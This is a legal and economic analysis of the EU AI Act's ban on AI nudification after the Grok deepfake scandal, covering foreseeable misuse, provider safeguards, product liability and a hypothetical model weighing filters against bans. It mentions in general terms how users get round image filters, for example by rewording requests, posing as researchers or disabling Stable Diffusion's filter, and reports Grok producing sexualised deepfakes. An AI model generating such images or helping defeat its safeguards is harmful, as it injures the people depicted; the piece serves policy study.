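Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition does not require intent to harm. Suppose a firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants so that recruiters can read the best applications first. A busy recruiter may reject everyone outside the top thirty without reading their applications, and a manager may use the tool to rank existing staff and choose whom to dismiss. The firm could expect both uses even though it did not intend them.

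Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life, in four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Evaluate the risks that may arise from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that appear when the provider monitors the system after sale.
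4. Adopt appropriate measures against the risks.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers the information and training they need. The hiring firm could program its tool to accept a rejection only after the recruiter has opened the application. If that change was feasible, a line in the manual telling recruiters to read everything would probably not be enough. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

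Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, which leaves a gap for general-purpose ones. If a provider consistently excludes every high-risk use of its office assistant, Article 9 doesn't require it to plan for employers who ignore the exclusion, even if it expects many to do so. The Act's newest ban doesn't have this gap, because it covers AI systems whether or not they are high-risk.

### The Grok scandal

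In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added a picture-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Users then made and shared an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls on X (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*). Regulators almost immediately opened investigations into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and under EU data-protection law.

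*Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), mainly criticises those laws for taking effect only after the harm and relying on victims to find and report the images themselves. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. That total is broad, since only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while 22 had a page on a site that linked to a "nudifier", an app that makes a clothed person look naked. But the brief's main criticism doesn't depend on the total.

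A ban on apps intended for undressing people would have covered nudification apps but probably not Grok, which xAI offered as a general assistant. EU legislators wrote a rule that covers both. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the Parliament approved the rule in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 as part of the Digital Omnibus, and it has applied since 2 December.

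### Two routes to a banned system

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. Point (ba) bans the supply and use of AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or such a person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) does the same for child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, such as one for the police.

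On their own, these points would work as an any-purpose taint rule. Most capable image models can produce such a picture if someone tries hard enough, so most would be illegal. Article 5(1a) prevents this by limiting the ban on providers to two routes:

- **Purpose:** producing the material "is the intended purpose of the AI system".
- **Missing safeguards:** the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".

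The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account. They must also correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. Officials judge foreseeability from the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions, so they don't have to rely on the provider's marketing.

A dedicated nudifier falls under the purpose route. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes services that need only an email address and an ordinary portrait to produce a realistic nude, with the first few pictures free. Even if the seller called its app an art tool, officials could use its advertising as evidence of its purpose. If that failed, they could use the safeguards route, since the app generates nude images of people on request.

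A company could still sell a tool for making intimate images of consenting adults. Under Recital 12 of the amending regulation, such a tool should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A checkbox saying "I have permission" would hardly be reliable. In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, the researcher Silvia Semenzin argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they refused.

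The safeguards route is the main concern for the provider of a general image model. The provider can keep the model's ability to draw people, even nudes, if it has adequate protection against the forbidden images. Filtering is easier because the ban doesn't cover cartoons, invented people, or edits that only brighten an existing intimate picture. It also doesn't cover a realistic picture of a stranger in a bikini if no intimate parts are visible, even if she finds it humiliating.

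| Who does what | Which test applies? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A website undresses people in photos without their consent | Provider's purpose | Banned |
| A general image model undresses people on request and has no filter | Provider's safeguards | Banned |
| A general image model reliably refuses, and its provider fixes the bypasses people report | Provider's safeguards | Lawful |
| An advertising agency gets around a model's filter to undress an actor without her consent | Deployer's purpose | Banned |
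| An advertising agency makes shampoo posters with an unfiltered model | Deployer's purpose | Lawful for the agency |

As it worked in January, Grok would very likely have failed on safeguards, because users repeatedly got the forbidden images from an ordinary feature without altering any software, and the misuse was publicly known.

Dedicated nudifiers are easier to classify than general models but harder to stop, because many are on small sites outside the EU. So the European Commission has also turned to the services that lead users to them. On the day the ban began to apply, it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they had done to limit the spread of nudifiers, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

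### Deployers and private users

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material". Recital 12 confirms that the ban doesn't cover a deployer that generates such material by accident, or one that does lawful work with a system that lacks the safeguards its provider should have added. The agency in the last row of the table therefore doesn't break the ban, even if the model unexpectedly produces a nude image of the actor in the advertisement.

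This difference is fair because the agency knows its own purpose but can't retrain the model. The provider can, but it can't know every user's purpose, so the law also judges it by its precautions. If a deployer deliberately gets around good safeguards, only the deployer breaks the ban, as long as the provider responds properly once it learns of the bypass.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so Stanciuc goes too far in writing that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. A teenager who uses one at home to make a classmate appear naked in a photo is probably not a deployer. He may still be committing a crime under national law, which the ban doesn't replace, and the company that supplied the app may have broken the Act.

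### What counts as adequate

The main objection to the safeguards route is that the Act's articles don't define "reasonable and adequate", although the penalties are the heaviest in the Act. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For start-ups and other small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €140,000.

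In April, before legislators had settled the text, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch (2026) asked them to define clearly when an image, video or audio editor falls under the ban. It wanted the ban to cover only systems whose providers neither install adequate safeguards nor act on misuse. The final text is somewhat stricter, since a provider has to do both to avoid the ban.

Recital 12 partly addresses the objection. It lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. Copying a competitor's filter is therefore not enough if the filter doesn't work.

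The Commission has also published draft guidelines to help providers comply with the ban, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, but the ban already applies. Neither guidelines nor recitals can override the article. The article's phrase "reliably prevent" suggests that almost nothing gets through, so it is stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce", which accepts some failures. A court would probably use the recital to read the article less strictly, because no filter is perfect and a strict reading would ban nearly every image model.

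The state of the art is also a weak benchmark. Köver cites OpenAI and Google as examples of companies that block requests for nudes of real people, but adds that users can get around the blocks. If users can bypass every leading filter, a provider could match its competitors and still let through thousands of images. Officials should therefore treat the industry's best practice as a minimum and put more weight on results.

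Open wording has an advantage here. If legislators had listed the required filters in July, users might have found ways around them by December, and a provider could lawfully have kept using the same filters. The Commission will have to make the judgement for Grok, because the Omnibus makes it responsible for AI systems inside very large online platforms such as X.

### Compensation for defective software

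Fines don't compensate victims, but the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) may help some of them. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software, whether it runs on a customer's laptop or on the maker's servers.

A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One factor is the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by a child. Under the directive, safeguards therefore count as features of the product, so a provider can't escape liability by showing how hard it worked on a filter that failed. It normally has a defence, though, if nobody could have discovered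 the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

A maker that keeps control of a product after selling it stays responsible for it longer. Judges normally assess a product as it was when it went on sale, but if the maker keeps control afterwards, they assess it as it was when that control ended. The maker is also liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply updates the product needed to stay safe. A provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it the whole time. If someone publishes a dangerous way to bypass its safeguards in March and the provider still hasn't fixed it in June, the provider can't defend itself by saying the product was safe at launch.

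An injured user's own fault can reduce the award. Suppose a general chatbot gives a man faulty instructions for rewiring a lamp, and he suffers burns that cost him €50,000. If the chatbot told him to switch off the power and he didn't, a court might put 40% of the blame on him and award €30,000. A third party's fault doesn't reduce the award, so the provider of a defective image generator would owe the person in the picture full compensation even though someone else typed the request. That person would still have to show damage that the directive covers, such as a medically recognised psychological injury. Loss of privacy alone doesn't qualify.

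Providers will probably reply that a chatbot's answer is information, not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product just because it printed bad health advice, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's recitals also exclude information. But a chatbot's software composes the advice itself, so a court could treat a dangerous answer as a malfunction. Until a court decides, claims over bad answers will be much less certain than claims over, say, software that overheats a battery.

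The directive has two rules on mixed use. A woman can claim for a laptop she uses for both work and private life, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. But she can't claim for lost files if she used them for work at all.

### How probable is "foreseeable"?

Neither the AI Act nor the directive gives a percentage. This hardly matters for well-known misuse. Since the Grok scandal, a company that sells photo editing cannot call undressing people in photos unforeseeable, so its case will depend almost entirely on its safeguards. Foreseeability matters more when users invent a new kind of misuse and the provider has had no warning.

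The word "reproducible" excludes flukes, but officials still have to decide whether to measure the success rate per attempt or per user. Suppose a forbidden request gets past a model's safeguards 1% of the time. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). If the provider suspends an account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Officials should therefore test what a persistent user can get, and give providers credit for detecting repeated attempts.

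### Evidence that safeguards work

A provider needs many tests to show that a failure is rare. If its system fails once in 10,000 forbidden requests, 1,000 tests will show no failures about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. The tests also have to include disguised requests, because people who want these images will try more than the obvious wording.

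Safeguards against child abuse material are also difficult to test, since a tester may have to try to produce something illegal. Recital 13 says that the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate testing where national law provides a defence. A company may therefore be able to collect better evidence in some countries than in others.

Officials also need to know how often a filter refuses lawful requests. Suppose a service receives 100 million image requests a month, of which 10,000 are forbidden. A filter that catches 99% of the forbidden requests lets 100 through. If it also refuses 0.1% of the rest, it turns away about 100,000 lawful requests, some of them from doctors and artists. A stricter setting might stop 90 of the 100 forbidden requests that got through, but refuse a million lawful ones. The word "reasonable" lets officials take lawful requests refused by the filter into account, though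 they should accept many such refusals to block images this harmful.

### Models that anyone can download

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems, but not those that fall under Article 5, according to the text of the Act published by Osborne Clarke.

A company that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies, but before release it can remove sexual images from the training data and test whether the finished model produces them anyway. A filter outside the model is a much weaker safeguard. The openly released Stable Diffusion originally came with one that users could disable by changing a line or two of code. Such a small change is hardly a "significant technical modification", so a provider couldn't safely rely on such a filter. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of nude photographs is more likely to count as significant.

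Once a system has been released, recital 12 requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider distributed it, and specifically mentions open-source releases. The provider could fix the next version and ask hosting sites to remove copies that people have adapted for undressing.

According to Köver, anyone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result as a new system. This rule applies to a business that sells the altered model, but it is harder to apply to a hobbyist who gives the model away, because the Act defines supply as part of a commercial activity. It doesn't cover someone who runs the model only for personal use. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. Köver reports AlgorithmWatch's warning that making developers liable for every misuse by strangers would hold back free research and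 leave the market to a few large companies. The two positions are compatible if the developer's duty is limited to what it can do before release and the person who removes the safeguards is responsible for the rest.

The ban in Article 5 of the Act applies to AI systems, so a company that publishes only a model's weights could argue that it has not supplied a system, and that the provider is whoever adds an interface. If a court agreed, the ban would not cover the developer, who chose the training data and was the only one in a position to clean it. Legislators could fix this by applying the safeguards duty to image models as well as to the systems people build on them.

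## One model under each test

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose model, Alder, on its own servers and sells access to anyone who wants it. Alder handles a billion requests a month, which is modest for a popular product. People were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*.

### What people ask Alder

The shares for Alder's ordinary uses are based on those for ChatGPT in September 2026, rounded to whole numbers. Most come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the files OpenAI published in October. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) gives a share for information-seeking about as large as that for writing. The last row is the remainder.

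| Use | Share | Requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 28% | 280 million |
| Writing and editing | 21% | 210 million |
| Looking things up | 21% | 210 million |
| Images and other media | 9% | 90 million |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 5% | 50 million |
| Self-expression and everything else | 16% | 160 million |

About a third of the requests in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) are for work, though the data leaves out corporate accounts. Other models have a different mix of uses. Coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder.

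Everything else about Alder is invented. The most important invented number is the rate of forbidden use, which is one request in a million. The only forbidden use in this example is asking for help breaking into someone else's computer system.

Published usage studies could easily miss a use that rare. OpenAI's software classifies a sample of a million messages a month, and a random sample of that size from Alder would contain no forbidden requests about 37% of the time. OpenAI also withholds any count of 100 or fewer, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026), so a use must make up roughly one request in 10,000 to appear in the files. On Alder, people could make nearly 100,000 break-in requests a month without reaching that level. The sample also leaves out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, a group that might well include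 careful criminals.

### Seven drafts of one law

Suppose a legislature wants to keep break-in software off the market and has seven drafts of a statute, each with a different test.

| Test | Verdict on Alder | Evidence needed | Who must supply it | How someone could manipulate the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | Fails an exemption for models used solely for security research, but escapes an offence limited to models made solely for break-ins | Every purpose the model serves | The company for the exemption, the prosecutor for the offence | Add a trivial lawful feature to a break-in tool |
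| Primary purpose | Lawful | A ranking of uses, motives or design aims | The company, from its logs and development records | Choose categories that put a respectable use first |
| Any-purpose taint | Banned | One forbidden request | The regulator, or anyone who complains | Send a forbidden request to a competitor's model |
| Substantial lawful use | Lawful | One real and substantial lawful use | The company | Bundle a break-in tool with something useful |
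| Apportionment | About 999,999,000 requests lawful, about 1,000 unlawful | The purpose of each request | The company, from its logs | Users lie about their purpose or split up a project |
| Foreseeable use alone | Banned | The misuse to expect across the whole service | The regulator, mostly from the company's records | The company avoids looking for misuse |
| Foreseeable use with a safeguard duty | Lawful if the safeguards are adequate | How much misuse gets through, and how many lawful requests the safeguards refuse | The company, with outside checks | Test the safeguards only with obvious requests |

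Under most of these drafts, the company gets the same verdict whether it works hard to prevent break-ins or does nothing. The verdict depends on Alder's other uses under the sole-purpose, primary-purpose and lawful-use drafts. A good filter doesn't help under the taint draft or the draft on foreseeable use alone, because the company would still expect some forbidden requests to get through. Apportionment separates the 1,000 bad requests from the rest, but it leaves open what the company must do about them. Only the last draft gives the company a direct legal reason to install a filter.

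The primary-purpose verdict is stable here, but eligibility for a legal benefit based on the same test might not be. Rijo reports that work accounted for 51.6% of consumer requests to ChatGPT in July 2024 and 32.2% in September 2026. If there were a tax break for software that people use mainly for work, ChatGPT would have qualified on the first date but not the second.

The choice of categories also has a good deal of influence over which use ranks first. Coding leads on Claude if officials treat it as a single use. Anthropic's March report (2026) used narrower categories and found that the ten most common tasks together made up only 19% of use on Claude.ai. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) divides work use alone into 165 activities. With categories that narrow, the top use might account for a few per cent of the total.

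The result also depends on the unit of measurement. In Anthropic's June data on work conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation took about a fifth as many. An official who counted tokens instead of conversations would give an app at least fifteen times the weight of an explanation. Both counts are defensible, and a company would probably submit the one that suited it.

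The company holds most of the evidence in the table. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs". In the pilot it describes, three outside research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data for them. A regulator would depend on the company in much the same way unless the statute let its inspectors search the logs themselves.

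### Why taint catches every popular model

Let N be the number of requests and p the share that are forbidden. The expected number of forbidden requests is pN, which for Alder is 1,000 a month. If the requests are independent, each is innocent with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all are innocent is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For a billion requests, that is about 5 × 10<sup>−435</sup>.

With the same users and the same model, the result depends almost entirely on the size of the service:

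| Requests a month | Expected forbidden requests | Chance of a month with none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically zero |

A service that receives about 693,000 requests in a month has an even chance of receiving no forbidden ones. A popular product would pass that number within its first hours. Real requests are not fully independent, since one determined person may send fifty. But even if only 20 people sent all 1,000 of Alder's forbidden requests in a typical month, the chance of a month with no such person would be about one in 485 million.

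A filter can't realistically solve the company's problem either. If it stops 95% of forbidden requests, about 50 still get through each month, and the chance of a month in which none do is still negligible. For an even chance of such a month, the filter would have to stop more than 99.93% of forbidden requests.

A taint rule applied to users' purposes therefore mostly limits how widely a service can be used, and companies could respond by making their services look smaller. If Alder's owner divided the service among 1,000 subsidiaries with a million requests each, about 370 of them would receive no forbidden requests in a given month, but the public would still face the same 1,000 forbidden requests in total.

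### What a safeguard is worth

The remaining options are to leave Alder alone, require a safeguard or ban the model. A simple comparison puts a value on each, using an average benefit B for each ordinary request and an average harm H for each forbidden request that Alder answers. H has to include the many attempts that come to nothing. The safeguard stops a share d of forbidden requests, but it also refuses a share f of ordinary ones. Per request, the options are worth:

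- **Leave the model alone:** (1 − p)B − pH
- **Require the safeguard:** (1 − f)(1 − p)B − (1 − d)pH, less the safeguard's own cost
- **Ban the model:** 0

Suppose an ordinary request is worth 20 cents, and the safeguard stops 95% of forbidden requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones. If a successful forbidden request does $1 million of harm on average, a one-in-a-million chance of one amounts to $1 of expected harm per request. Without the safeguard, Alder then produces 20 cents of benefit and $1 of expected harm per request, a net loss of 80 cents. The safeguard reduces the benefit to 19.9 cents and the expected harm to 5 cents, for a net gain of 14.9 cents.

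The same calculation for three levels of harm, with a safeguard that costs next to nothing to run, gives these values per request:

| Harm per forbidden request (H) | Leave alone | Safeguard | Ban | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0.10 | $0.194 | $0 | Safeguard |
| $1 million | −$0.80 | $0.149 | $0 | Safeguard |
| $10 million | −$9.80 | −$0.301 | $0 | Ban |

The safeguard is the best of the three options when the harm is between about $1,050 and $4 million. Below that range, its mistaken refusals cost more than the harm it prevents. Above it, the harm from the 50 forbidden requests that get through outweighs Alder's total benefit to its other users.

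The result doesn't depend much on the assumed cost of the safeguard. In the $100,000 case, the safeguard could cost up to 9.4 cents a request, or $94 million a month, before leaving Alder alone became the better choice. In the $1 million case, it could cost up to 14.9 cents a request before a ban became the better choice.

The safeguard stops 950 forbidden requests a month and about five million ordinary ones, so only about one refusal in 5,000 is correct. That error rate may be acceptable when a refusal costs someone 20 cents. Closing the account of everyone the safeguard stopped, or reporting them to the police, would be indefensible because nearly all of them are innocent.

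The ban is the better option in the $10 million case only because the comparison includes just one safeguard. Suppose the company could switch to a stricter filter that stopped 99% of forbidden requests and 5% of ordinary ones. The new filter would refuse 50 million ordinary requests a month, ten times as many as before, but Alder would be worth 9 cents a request instead of losing 30. A regulator should therefore find out whether a stricter filter exists before banning a model.

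### Making the company choose the safeguard

The company won't necessarily choose the option that is best for everyone, because it receives only part of the benefit and may pay for none of the harm. Economists have studied this problem under the name "indirect liability", which is what they usually call secondary liability, the courts' term.

Landes and Lichtman (2003), in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, argue that the case for holding a supplier responsible for its customers' infringement is stronger when infringement does more harm, when the product's lawful uses are worth less, and when the supplier can cheaply reduce infringement without interfering much with lawful use. It is also stronger when suing the supplier saves more of the cost of pursuing users one by one.

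The comparison already includes most of this, as H, B and the safeguard's cost and error rates. It leaves out the saving in enforcement because it assumes that nobody else stops Alder's forbidden users. If the police deterred two-thirds of them, the original safeguard would beat a ban by about 3 cents a request, even in the $10 million case.

Landes and Lichtman also joined Arrow, Ayres and other scholars on a *Grokster* brief that presented the economics of deterrence to the Supreme Court, but the Court did not adopt a cost comparison.

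Critics of indirect liability replied that courts can judge direct infringers one at a time, whereas a lawsuit against a toolmaker tends to permit or condemn all of the tool's uses together. They feared that this would discourage people from making new tools and investing in them. Alder shows how that could happen. Suppose the company keeps 2 of the 20 cents of benefit as profit, and H is $1 million:

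| Liability rule | Company's result without the safeguard | Company's result with the safeguard | What the company does | Result for everyone, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 cents | 1.99 cents | Sells without the safeguard | −80 cents |
| For all foreseeable harm | −98 cents | −3.01 cents | Withdraws Alder | 0 |
| Only if it lacks an adequate safeguard | −98 cents | 1.99 cents | Sells with the safeguard | 14.9 cents |

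With no liability, which is close to the position of a US copyright supplier after *Cox*, the company has no financial reason to add the safeguard, because it would only lose a little revenue by doing so. With liability for all foreseeable harm, the company withdraws a product whose value to users would have far exceeded the harm it caused, so the critics were right to worry about that rule. A safeguard duty avoids both results in this case, because the company can escape liability by adding a safeguard that it can afford.

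The duty still depends on officials setting the right standard. If H is $10 million and they accept the 95% filter as adequate, the company still earns 1.99 cents a request while the public loses about 30 cents. Alder is worth having only if they require a filter that stops at least 98% of forbidden requests. The catch rate that counts as adequate therefore has to vary with the harm.

Some later critics would require reasonable precautions and also replace copyright's fixed statutory damages with the supplier's profits from the infringement. That would have spared the internet provider Cox a billion-dollar verdict. For rare and serious harms, however, the remedy would be far too weak. Alder's 1,000 forbidden requests bring in $20 a month at 2 cents each, and losing that would not be enough to make any company build a filter.

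### What the comparison leaves out

No one knows H for a general-purpose model. The average may depend on a few disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that H is $100,000 and a 10% chance that it is $50 million. The safeguard is the better choice at the most likely figure, but the average is $5.09 million. At that average, the safeguard loses about 5.6 cents a request and a ban does better. If the experts put the chance of $50 million at 5% instead, the safeguard would do better than a ban. Liability is also much less effective for very large harms, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

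The comparison also treats Alder as the only model available, which is why a ban is worth exactly zero. Many users would in fact move to another model. If 90% of them switched to an unguarded competitor, a ban on Alder would still leave 900 forbidden requests a month. The safeguard would leave 905, made up of the 50 it lets through and the 855 that would go elsewhere if 90% of the people it stopped also switched. In such a market, a rule for one provider achieves little, however well designed. Imposing the same safeguard duty on every provider would do much more, though it would be hard to enforce against models that people run on their own computers.

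Averages also hide a problem with B. A rewritten email may be worth about 20 cents, but a filter for break-in requests won't make its mistakes evenly across all requests. It will often refuse security staff trying to protect a hospital's network. If the ordinary requests it stopped were worth $20 each, the safeguard would destroy 10 cents of benefit per request overall and prevent 9.5 cents of harm in the $100,000 case. Leaving Alder alone would then be slightly better, even though the average benefit was still 20 cents.

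Some benefits don't have a price. Anthropic found that requests for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m. An economist could ask people what they would pay for advice at that hour, but their answers would depend partly on how much money they had. Once the safeguard is in place, every user also loses a little of the freedom to ask an embarrassing question without a company inspecting it for signs of crime, and that loss would be hard to price too.

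The 95% catch rate is the least reliable number, because the people the filter stops will try to defeat it. They can reword a request, pose as security researchers or share a method that worked. If they reduced the catch rate to 80%, the safeguard in the $1 million case would go from a gain of 14.9 cents a request to a loss of 0.1 cents, and a ban would be slightly better. The launch tests a regulator relied on to approve the filter would no longer show how well it works. The company would have to keep testing the filter against new methods, and the regulator would need the results often enough to act on them.
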